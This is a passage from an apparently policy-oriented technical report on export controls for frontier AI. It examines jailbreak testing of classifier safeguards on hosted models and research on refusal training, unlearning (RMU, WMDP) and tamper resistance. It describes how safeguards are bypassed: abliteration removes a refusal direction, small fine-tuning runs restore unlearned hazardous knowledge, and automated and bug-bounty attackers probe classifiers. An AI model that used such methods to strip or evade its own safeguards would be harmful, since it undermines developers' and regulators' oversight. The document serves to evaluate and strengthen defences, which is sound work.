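| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes into a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The safeguards withhold nearly everything on the Firefox test, but a regulator who looked only at CyberGym would conclude that they withhold very little. Provided the classifiers work, these results show that Fable 5 is much worse than Mythos 5 at building exploits, not that it can't hack. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, so a user may get less from it than these scores suggest.

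Anthropic did not publish Fable 5's own scores on these tests. It inferred that the scores would be nearly identical to Opus 4.8's, because the classifiers flagged runs so consistently. On ExploitBench, they flagged 407 of 410 runs. Each run could last 300 turns, and the classifiers intervened after 27 on average, so Fable 5 did some of the early work itself. In a separate set of runs, Anthropic blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and reported that Fable 5 made no progress.

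Those runs, in which nobody tried to evade the safeguards, support the behaviour claim that Fable 5 doesn't show its hacking skills to someone who simply asks. Anthropic made a bounded claim about determined users, saying it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Its main worry was a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that unlocks most or all hacking tasks at once.

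| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some multi-step tasks, unreliably |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two bypasses, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
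| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier bypass | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns a run, with restarts | 5% of mostly simple tasks completed |

Anthropic chose tasks that older models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. With the same automated attacker and their default safeguards, Opus 4.7 completed 73 percent of the tasks and Opus 4.8 completed 57 percent. This is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were much stronger than those of earlier models.

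The evidence on determined attackers is weaker. The British institute was still improving its attack when Anthropic released the model, and it warned that the time it spent on the attack was a poor measure of robustness because its schedule was compressed. Bug bounty participants could not automate their attacks through an API or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a paying customer could do. Trajectory Labs' result is also more worrying than it looks, because its testers got a Firefox exploit out of Opus 4.8, which is bad at writing them. If the same bypass had worked on Fable 5, they would have had a model that succeeds ten times as often, though it might not have worked because Anthropic trains a separate probe for each model.

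The company wanted any universal bypass to be slow and expensive enough that its staff would notice the attack and stop it before anyone used it at scale, but it never promised that the safeguards were unbreakable. Its argument is reasonable for a hosted model and depends as much on the speed of the developer's monitoring as on the classifiers. A regulator would therefore have to test the monitoring too, for instance by running a secret attack and timing the response.

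### Did the bypass expose anything new?

The government thought the bypass was serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science council, as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the warning came from a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides. Officials say in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the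 job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

Anthropic had itself decided that the unguarded model was too dangerous for the public, which supports the government's position. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if people can easily bypass the safeguards, Fable 5 could pose a foreseeable risk large enough that it would justify intervention in another industry.

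Anthropic replied in a June 12 statement that the bypass was narrow and that it had seen only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow bypass, no leading developer could release anything. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after two weeks of testing, reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tried eight other models on the one exploit demonstration, which the June 12 statement had not mentioned, and all of them could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

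Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had advised on international export controls, read a copy of the Amazon research that Anthropic gave her. She concluded that it showed normal defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. She and dozens of other specialists signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. They went further than Anthropic, arguing that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at hacking compared with rivals. Anthropic could not easily have made that argument, because it had advertised Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

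The comparison with weaker models shows that the results in Amazon's report were available elsewhere, but not that the bypass would have failed on harder tasks. If every model can solve a task, a fully unlocked Mythos 5 and a barely unlocked one may give much the same answer, so the task cannot be used to measure how much capability the bypass unlocked. The Firefox test would have been more informative because Mythos 5 succeeds on 88.4 percent of attempts and Opus 4.8 on 8.8 percent. A high success rate through the bypass would have shown that it gave access to the stronger model's skill. Anthropic's accounts of the episode describe no such test.

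Anthropic seems to have been right about what Amazon's researchers obtained. Nobody publicly demonstrated or ruled out the government's larger fear, that the same method could have obtained much more. An Amazon spokesperson told Fox Business that the company doesn't share details of such discussions with governments.

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything, and that officials, when they first called, gave no details and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. These accounts may be partly compatible, because Anthropic could have been willing to fix the model but unwilling to withdraw it.

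### The proof offered for lifting the controls

Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the method in Amazon's report, and its post said the classifier blocked that method in "over 99%" of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* put the figure at 99.9 percent, which is more specific than Anthropic's post. Anthropic did not say how many attempts its figure was based on or how much the testers varied the method.

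If 1 percent of attempts get through, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. On a hosted service, the developer can see the failed attempts and close the account. Anthropic also said that the few answers that get through may contain information, but too little detail to help an attacker. But the 1 percent figure measures how well the company fixed a known weakness, not how long an attacker would need to find another.

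CAISI's tests could have supplied that estimate. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account includes no hours of testing, methods or failure rates. The Center for AI Safety mentions reports that, shortly before the dispute, administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", so officials were evidently satisfied, but other countries and rival developers can't tell what satisfied them.

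It is also odd that CAISI found the old safeguards strong. If they were, the new classifier was a small fix, and the case for suspending the model looks weaker. The government may have wanted the fix anyway, or given weight to Anthropic's promises of earlier access to future models and faster sharing of information about bypasses.

Anthropic's last proposal was a common scale for the severity of a bypass, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four parts:

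- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different hacking tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

In Anthropic's published draft, scorers add up the four scores and convert the total into a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. They may raise the final level if they think the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass gets a level of 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any tool could, would score high, but the same bypass would score zero today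 because every scanner detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's finding would probably score zero as well. But it is a weakness that scoring stops when a finding shows no capability gain. If a researcher demonstrates a powerful bypass on an easy example, scorers who judge only that example will see no gain and never assess the bypass's breadth. They would need to try the method on hard tasks before applying the rule.

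*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), written by Ben Hayum and published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a process that would require something close to this. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive each jailbreak report, reproduce the attack and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. Officials would then judge how many kinds of request the method unlocks, whether it works for long tasks as well as single questions, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could repeat it. This seems better suited to export decisions because the developer wouldn't be scoring its own product.

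Both scales rate one bypass at a time, so neither measures how well a model resists attack overall. They can help a regulator respond after someone reports a bypass, but a model with no reported bypass has no score, which could mean that it is secure or that few people have tried to bypass its safeguards.

### An attempt at real reduction: Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, two months before Fable 5, as the first test of the new safeguards on a less capable model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that during training the company also experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which suggests lowering those skills while leaving others alone. If that worked, the change would be in the weights and would remain after a sale, though a buyer might be able to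 reverse it.

Natural20's newsletter report *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* says the company gave no technical details of the method. On a personal blog, jcmunera reports CyberGym scores of 73.1 percent for Opus 4.7 and 83.1 percent for Mythos Preview, and treats the gap as intentional. The gap is hard to interpret, though, because Mythos Preview was the more capable model in general and would probably have scored higher anyway.

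Opus 4.6, the previous model in the same line, is a fairer comparison. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi judged from the system card that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had similar cyber abilities, while Anthropic advertised clear gains in software engineering. A successful reduction of cyber abilities might produce this pattern, but so might ordinary training that happened to include little security work.

Separating these explanations would take a copy of Opus 4.7 trained the same way but without the reduction, and only Anthropic could have one. An outsider could compare Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on matched hacking and coding tasks, but Opus 4.7 also came with automatic blocks, which would cause some of the failures. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which might get around part of that problem, but they still couldn't fine-tune the model to see whether the skills came back.

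Opus 4.7 retained a good deal of capability after the reduction. When Anthropic later chose tasks for testing Fable 5's safeguards, including exploits, ransomware and worms, it picked ones that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. Opus 4.7 would have made a poor export version if its training had been the only safeguard.

### Scores with and without safeguards in later models

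With Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, Anthropic continued to measure a model's underlying hacking skill separately from its safeguards, then choose safeguards to match. Sonnet 5 is much weaker at hacking than Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it lighter safeguards like those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them, and Anthropic gave it Fable 5's safeguards with one change.

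A regulator should ask for both measurements, and for tests aimed at the capability in question. The June system card includes a broad test of harmful requests, which used single questions covering 16 kinds of misuse. Fable 5 responded harmlessly 96.94 percent of the time and Mythos 5 97.09 percent, so anyone relying on that test would have missed the difference in hacking ability.

The one change for Opus 5 was that users could now look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic made the same change for Fable 5.1, the next guarded model, whose unguarded version is Mythos 5.1. In June, Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get Fable 5 to find flaws, but later customers could ask for that kind of help directly. This fits Anthropic's view that the work was low-risk. It also shows how easily a developer can change what a hosted model will do without changing its weights. An approval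 based on classifiers would have to specify their version and settings, and it would have to lapse or go back for review when the developer loosens them.

### Limits by nationality and the cost of wrong blocks

The June order was aimed at foreign users, but it cut off Americans as well because Anthropic couldn't tell the two apart. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for checking nationality. An account's billing address or apparent location wouldn't be enough, because the order covered foreigners living in the United States. A citizen with a valid account could also pass answers to someone else.

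The rule also covered people the government presumably wanted to keep working. Rozenshtein notes that controls on the weights alone could bar foreign researchers at Anthropic from the models they were supposed to fix.

The partial relief on June 26 set a much more practical limit by letting Anthropic give access to organisations on a list that officials had approved. Officials allowed this for Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards, four days before they allowed the public to use the version that has them. The government was evidently less concerned about what the model could do when it had a short list of known users. A developer could sell to approved foreign organisations in the same way, although each organisation would still have to control its own accounts.

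The safeguards also interfere with harmless use. At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8. Nearly all of those sessions were probably harmless. If one session in 1,000 were a serious attempt at misuse, the classifiers caught every one, and 5 percent of sessions triggered a switch, then 98 percent of the switched sessions would be harmless. In Anthropic's test of harmless requests, Fable 5 refused only 0.01 percent, but the test covered sensitive subjects in general, and an answer from Opus 4.8 probably doesn't count as a refusal.

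The over-blocking mostly affects people who work in security. In their open letter, the experts said they joked about it on launch day, and Anthropic said the classifier it added in June would flag harmless coding and debugging even more often. American defenders can ask for Mythos 5, but since the June dispute, a foreign bank or hospital that wants it has to wait while Anthropic and the US government work out which international partners may have it.

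## Refusal training and unlearning: changes made after a model is trained

The cheapest way to make an export version is to alter a model the developer has already trained. The developer can use a short round of fine-tuning to teach the model to decline requests about the dangerous subject, or to try to remove what it knows about that subject. Both changes are in the weights, so a buyer receives them with the file, which was not true of the classifiers around Fable 5. But the buyer can fine-tune the model again. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, note that further training can undo either change, sometimes even when the training data looks harmless.

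### Why refusal training leaves the skill in place

To train refusals, a developer typically collects harmful requests, pairs each with one reply that declines and one that helps, and adjusts the model's weights until it favours declining. The model can learn this without losing the ability to help, because it only has to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones and begin its answer differently. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) argue in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that people who fine-tune a model for harmful use are often just removing its refusals, since the model already gained the knowledge in pretraining.

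Refusal also has a fairly simple form inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Earlier researchers had found that a single direction in these activations largely controls whether a chat model refuses. An attack called abliteration edits the weights to remove that direction, without any training. When Kuo and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with ordinary refusal training, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 13 to 85 percent on one benchmark and from 7 to 97 percent on another. They counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked, which makes the attack look stronger than a single attempt would be. But against models with extra safeguards, ten variants chosen in advance achieved on average 85 percent of the full effect.

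*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of refusals on released weights, covering nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers scored each model's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they complied. They ran up to 40 trials of each attack on each model to find good settings, and discarded any result where the model lost more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, an attack can make a model more compliant but much less capable. One Qwen model fell from 59 to 18 percent on MMLU-Pro when the researchers maximised harmfulness alone.

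Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models did no better in a smaller follow-up, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to help with harmful requests. For a buyer who holds the weights, refusal training therefore supports only the behaviour claim from the first section, that the model does not do X when asked.

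### RMU and the WMDP test

Unlearning is more ambitious. It aims to remove the knowledge itself, so that the model lacks it even if somebody persuades it to answer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the best-known attempt, presents a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, down from 4,157 in an early draft. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25 percent. A public list of dangerous facts would help attackers, so the experts who wrote the questions asked about related knowledge, such as published research that an attacker would need to understand first. Outside lawyers also checked the test against US export rules.

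Unlearning could remove the neighbouring knowledge from a model but leave the dangerous part. Li and colleagues checked for this using 122 biology questions they had held back because reviewers considered them too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the public questions are a fair proxy for testing knowledge of hazardous facts, though multiple-choice questions are a weaker test of whether a model could carry out a long piece of work.

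Their method in its final form is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It fine-tunes the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\,\lVert M(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\,\lVert M(x) - M_0(x) \rVert^2$$

The first term is the forget loss and the second is the retain loss. Their parts are:

- $D_f$, the forget set, contains text on the dangerous subject. For biology this was a collection of research papers, and for hacking it was passages from the code-sharing site GitHub.
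- $D_r$, the retain set, contains ordinary text from Wikipedia.
- $M(x)$ is the list of activations at one chosen layer when the altered model reads text $x$, and $M_0(x)$ is the same list from an untouched copy of the model.
- $u$ is a random direction that the developer picks before training, and $c$ sets how far along it the activations should go.
- $\alpha$ sets how much weight the retain loss gets.

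The forget loss pulls the activations for every dangerous text towards the same meaningless point, which leaves the later layers with little useful information. The retain loss keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. The developer has to choose $c$ carefully. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant that adjusts the distance based on the size of the original activations.

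These methods take little computing. When Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods, they trained each for 125 steps with four texts per step. A developer could make an RMU version of a small model in an afternoon, whereas data filtering requires training a new model from scratch.

*Zephyr RMU*, the description that accompanies the released model, gives these scores for Zephyr 7B, a small open model:

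| Test | Before | After RMU | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 25% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 25% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.1% | 57.1% | 25% |

According to the figures in *Zephyr RMU*, the model lost about five-sixths of its margin over guessing on both hazardous subjects, and one point on general knowledge. The cybersecurity result is less impressive than it looks, because the original model scored only 19 points above guessing.

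The small drop in general knowledge also doesn't reflect some damage to subjects closely related to the removed knowledge. In the early draft, which used a slightly different forget loss, Li and colleagues reported large drops in performance on introductory virology and computer security. A foreign hospital or security firm would be buying the model for its knowledge of those subjects.

The same draft included two tests of whether the knowledge was still reachable. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from the unlearned model's activations, and these did little better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for a prompt that would extract an answer, using only one question from each subject. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the full version of a 34-billion-parameter model, but still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps on the unlearned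 version. They proposed unlearning mainly for hosted models, with the full version available to approved users, so they were not claiming that unlearning would survive the release of the weights.

In most later tests, too, RMU was hard to circumvent through prompting. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, rewrote the WMDP biology questions as poems and conversations, translated them, and put irrelevant text in front of them. None of these changes raised the RMU model's accuracy much. With ELM, another unlearning method, adding filler text in Hindi raised accuracy to 57.3 percent, not far below the original model's 66.5 percent.

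Jang and colleagues also noticed that only 40 percent of the RMU model's replies were a single letter, as the test required. Those replies were right about 40 percent of the time, well above guessing. The overall score was therefore low partly because the model could no longer follow the format. Fan and colleagues found that the share of free-form answers matching the reference answer fell from 70 percent to 16 percent after RMU.

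### Bringing the knowledge back

A model that produces gibberish about viruses may have lost its knowledge of viruses, or may still have it but be unable to express it. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that RMU mostly leaves the knowledge in place and disrupts the model's ability to express it. RMU adds what the analysis calls "junk" to the model's activations whenever the subject comes up. When the researchers removed the junk with a simple edit, the model mostly became coherent again and recovered a significant proportion of its hazardous knowledge. It did not recover all of it, so RMU had done more than add junk.

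If unlearning mainly makes a model produce junk on certain topics, further training on almost anything might disturb that effect. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested this by fine-tuning unlearned models on between 5 and 1,000 examples. Some examples came from the material the developer had tried to remove, and others came from Wikipedia articles and other text with almost no connection to it. About ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capability of an RMU model. Those examples could not have taught the model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

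For an export version this is worse than a successful attack, because a buyer could restore the capability by accident while adapting the model to an ordinary job. It is less certain how often that would happen. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a different RMU model on mathematics problems and other unrelated tasks. This weakened the removal, but it still held up better than some rival methods. The choice of text and settings evidently matters a good deal. Fan and colleagues also found that rounding the weights to save memory could undo one method's removal of book contents, raising the score on that material from 2 to 30. Rounding did not restore hazardous knowledge in the WMDP models they tested.

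Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a more demanding experiment, starting from an exact definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the altered weights should give no clue as to which year is correct. In symbols,

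$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $\theta$ is the original weights, $U$ is the unlearning procedure, $Y$ is the correct answer, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it in four steps:

1. They collected facts that do not help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
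2. They applied unlearning to all of them.
3. They fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts, as an attacker might.
4. They tested it on another 157, which the fine-tuning had not included.

Training the model on one group of facts and testing it on another shows whether unlearning removed the facts or only hid them, because the first group cannot teach the second. If the model had lost the second group, it would still be guessing after the training. If unlearning had only taught it to suppress the whole set, training it to answer some of the questions would weaken the suppression for the rest. When an attacker trains on the same facts that the tester later asks about, a rising score could mean either that the model had kept the facts or that the attacker has just taught them again.

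After this training, models recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model had with the same training. The result held for RMU and two other methods, on historical dates, general knowledge and a cleaned-up version of WMDP. It often held even when the researchers made the unlearning strong enough to badly damage the model's other knowledge, so the weakness was not just a result of limiting the unlearning to keep the model useful.

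The 88 percent figure overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because a model that knows nothing still scores 25 percent by guessing. If the original model scored 65 percent, for example, recovering 88 percent of that would mean scoring about 57 percent, which is about four-fifths of the original margin over guessing.

They also ran a control with invented people and random years of birth. A model that had never seen these birthdays was trained on some of them and reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy on the rest, so the training taught it little about the birthdays it wasn't shown. They then built a model that knew the birthdays but hid some of them. Unlearning had reduced its accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 35 percent, and the same attack brought it back to 83 percent.

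When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then applied unlearning, less than 35 percent of the accuracy returned with two of the three methods. Knowledge from recent fine-tuning seems to be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. A seller who demonstrates unlearning on facts added by fine-tuning may therefore make it look much more effective than it would be on virology knowledge learned in pretraining.

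The experiment has two important limits for export checks. First, a low score after the attack doesn't prove removal, because unlearning might have hidden each fact in a different way, so that recovering some would not help recover others. Second, the design works for separate facts but not for skills such as writing code or hacking, which are hard to divide into parts that don't help with each other. The best test for telling hidden knowledge from removed knowledge therefore suits biology much better than cybersecurity.

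In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that after unlearning, the parts of a model that contributed to a fact mostly kept doing so, while other parts began to suppress it. Their method, SSIUU, penalises this added suppression during unlearning, so that the training has to weaken the original contribution instead. They then retrained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a tenth of the removed facts. Accuracy on the other removed facts rose from zero to 52.6 percent with RMU, but only to 14.8 percent with SSIUU. This is a substantial improvement, but the facts were about celebrities, and a larger attack on a Qwen model brought back 29.4 percent.

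The strictest standard would compare an unlearned model with one the developer had retrained without the dangerous material. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is generally infeasible for large models because retraining costs too much and outside auditors can't get the data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main families of unlearning methods and concludes that none meets this standard. It also argues that hazardous knowledge is one of the cases where methods must meet it.

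### Training a model to resist reversal

If fine-tuning undoes unlearning, a developer can try to prepare the model for it. This is the idea behind TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, the developer repeatedly takes a copy of the model, attacks it by fine-tuning, and measures how harmful the copy has become. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will achieve less. Kuo and colleagues write the main term as

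$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A_{\text{train}}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big(a(\theta)\big)\right]$$

where $a$ is an attack from the training list $A_{\text{train}}$, $a(\theta)$ is the weights after that attack, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attacked model does what the attacker wants. A second term, as in RMU, protects the model's ordinary abilities. The developer can use the method either to restrict dangerous knowledge or to make refusals harder to remove.

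Tamirisa and colleagues described TAR as the first method to stay robust under the attacks they considered. As the formula shows, the training lowers the average harm over the attacks on its list, so it gives no guarantee about other attacks. According to Deeb and Roger, the original paper showed that TAR was vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a common form of training that takes little compute and changes only a small number of values.

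Xiangyu Qi and colleagues then re-examined the result and found that it depended on the attack settings the developers had chosen. The developers had run many attacks in good faith but had not found the strongest ones. Kuo and colleagues call the fine-tuning adjustments that broke such safeguards trivial, and Hossain and colleagues cite the episode as a reason to build a common test.

Two studies from 2026 tested such defences against a wider range of attacks. Hossain and colleagues used the nine attacks described earlier on defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Kuo and colleagues applied abliteration to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training it with TAR or SEAM. SEAM is meant to arrange the weights so that any training step towards harmful answers also makes ordinary answers worse, leaving an attacker who keeps going with a useless model. The table also includes CRL, a defence that disrupts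 the activations that harmful requests produce. Lower numbers are better for the defender.

| Defence | Measure | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | Harmful requests answered after abliteration (Kuo and colleagues) | 85% | 73% |
| TAR | Harmful requests answered after abliteration (Kuo and colleagues) | 85% | 26% |
| TAR, its developers' own weights | Worst score across nine attacks (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.76 |
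| CRL, its developers' own weights | Worst score across nine attacks (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.87 |

SEAM failed because it relies on fine-tuning to backfire, and abliteration involves no fine-tuning. Abliteration removed the refusals, but the knowledge remained. TAR did best in both studies, but the version its developers released scored about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. Worse formatting accounted for 8 points of that loss, and wrong answers for the rest. Few customers would pay for such a model. A weaker model is also less useful to an attacker, so part of TAR's apparent resistance may just be lost ability.

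Hossain and colleagues also built their own versions of seven defences and applied each to three models. TAR lowered the average score across malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Four other defences changed that average by at most 0.04 on the two models with reported averages. The remaining two reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 percent, and those models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness after being attacked.

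Kuo and colleagues propose adding abliteration to the attacks that a developer simulates in training. This reduced the success of abliteration and a related attack by 10 to 20 percent. It will probably help against those attacks for some time, but the defense still depends on which attacks the developer simulates.

All these results concern refusals. Hossain and colleagues explicitly excluded defences meant to remove knowledge from the model, so their study doesn't show that resistant unlearning fails as badly. Fan and colleagues did test the unlearning form of TAR on WMDP, and found that less knowledge returned after retraining with TAR and most other methods designed for robustness than with the plain methods. But they retrained on the forgotten material for only 100 steps, and TAR again damaged the model's ability to answer open questions.

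The most promising newer method is MUDMAN, from *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Like TAR, it trains an attacked copy of the model and uses it to find what still needs removing. The researchers suspect that this works because ordinary unlearning only switches off the relevant parts of the network, after which training can no longer be used to find them, and attacking the copy switches them back on.

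MUDMAN's main addition is a rule about which weights it may change. For each weight, the developer calculates the change that would help the model forget and the change that would help it keep its other abilities. MUDMAN changes the weight only if the two point in the same direction. TAR and RMU, by contrast, do some damage to ordinary abilities and then try to repair it. MUDMAN also keeps the size of the forgetting steps constant, because they would otherwise shrink during training.

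Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40 percent at preventing recovery. In the biology test, they allowed general knowledge scores to fall by at most one percentage point, a far smaller loss than TAR has caused elsewhere. They also tried to remove the ability to write Python, so they have some evidence about a skill as well as facts.

There are several reasons not to rely on that figure yet. The models tested were small, with between 14 million and 1 billion parameters. The version of TAR in the comparison lacked one of its usual stages. On the biology test, a model that had undergone no unlearning scored only 43.5 percent after the same retraining, which left less than 19 points above guessing for any method to remove. The researchers also chose both methods' settings by searching for those that did best after a fixed amount of retraining, which was fair to TAR but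 fits both methods to one attack. They left evaluating the methods against jailbreaks and with Deeb and Roger's test to later work.

### Would a higher recovery cost be enough?

People who work on these defences can reasonably reply that a defence doesn't have to be perfect. Deeb and Roger, whose results are among the most damaging to unlearning, accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. If recovering it takes a month of expert work instead of an afternoon, some buyers will not bother, and a regulator could approve sales to them. The bounded claim allows for this argument, so the question is how much harder the defences make recovery.

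Hossain and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they ran one attack at two strengths. The weak attack had at most 64 training steps, and only 2 percent of its data was harmful. After the researchers tuned the defences to resist this attack, a defence called Booster lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one Qwen model and from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. A variant of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on another Llama model. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82.

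The defences therefore make attacks more expensive, but a buyer with the weights can still easily afford them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers put the best result at several hundred. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack costs tens of dollars, so even 40 full runs to find good settings, the most the researchers allowed themselves, would cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. The largest model in these studies had 70 billion parameters. A frontier model would cost more to attack, but a large firm or a government could probably afford it.

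The reply works much better for hosted fine-tuning, where the developer can limit the number of steps and remove most of the harmful examples, so that the attack closely resembles the weak one. Booster's result on the Qwen model would be valuable in that setting. It might also help honest buyers who hold the weights avoid removing a safeguard by accident, although the gains there look small so far. After harmless fine-tuning, the model with CRL had an average harmfulness score of 0.26, against 0.35 without it.

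How hard it is to recover unlearned knowledge also depends on what the attacker already has. If the standard is what buyers can already get elsewhere, restoring the capability to the export version only has to be harder than adding it to the best model that anyone can download. An unlearned model could meet this standard if the attacker had to find and supply all the missing knowledge. But Deeb and Roger trained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and recovered others that they had not supplied. A buyer with a few hundred facts about a dangerous subject could use the same method to recover more from an unlearned model, but not from a model that had never learned them.

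## Deep Ignorance and later tests of filtered training data

If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model should have no hidden knowledge of it for a buyer to uncover. Stephen Casper led the attacks in the best-known experiment on filtering. He said in the University of Oxford's announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

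Anyone with the weights and the right documents can teach a model something new, but teaching it a subject probably takes more work than uncovering knowledge already in its weights. Researchers have reached very different estimates of how much more, partly because they disagree about what counts as recovery.

### The filter and the models

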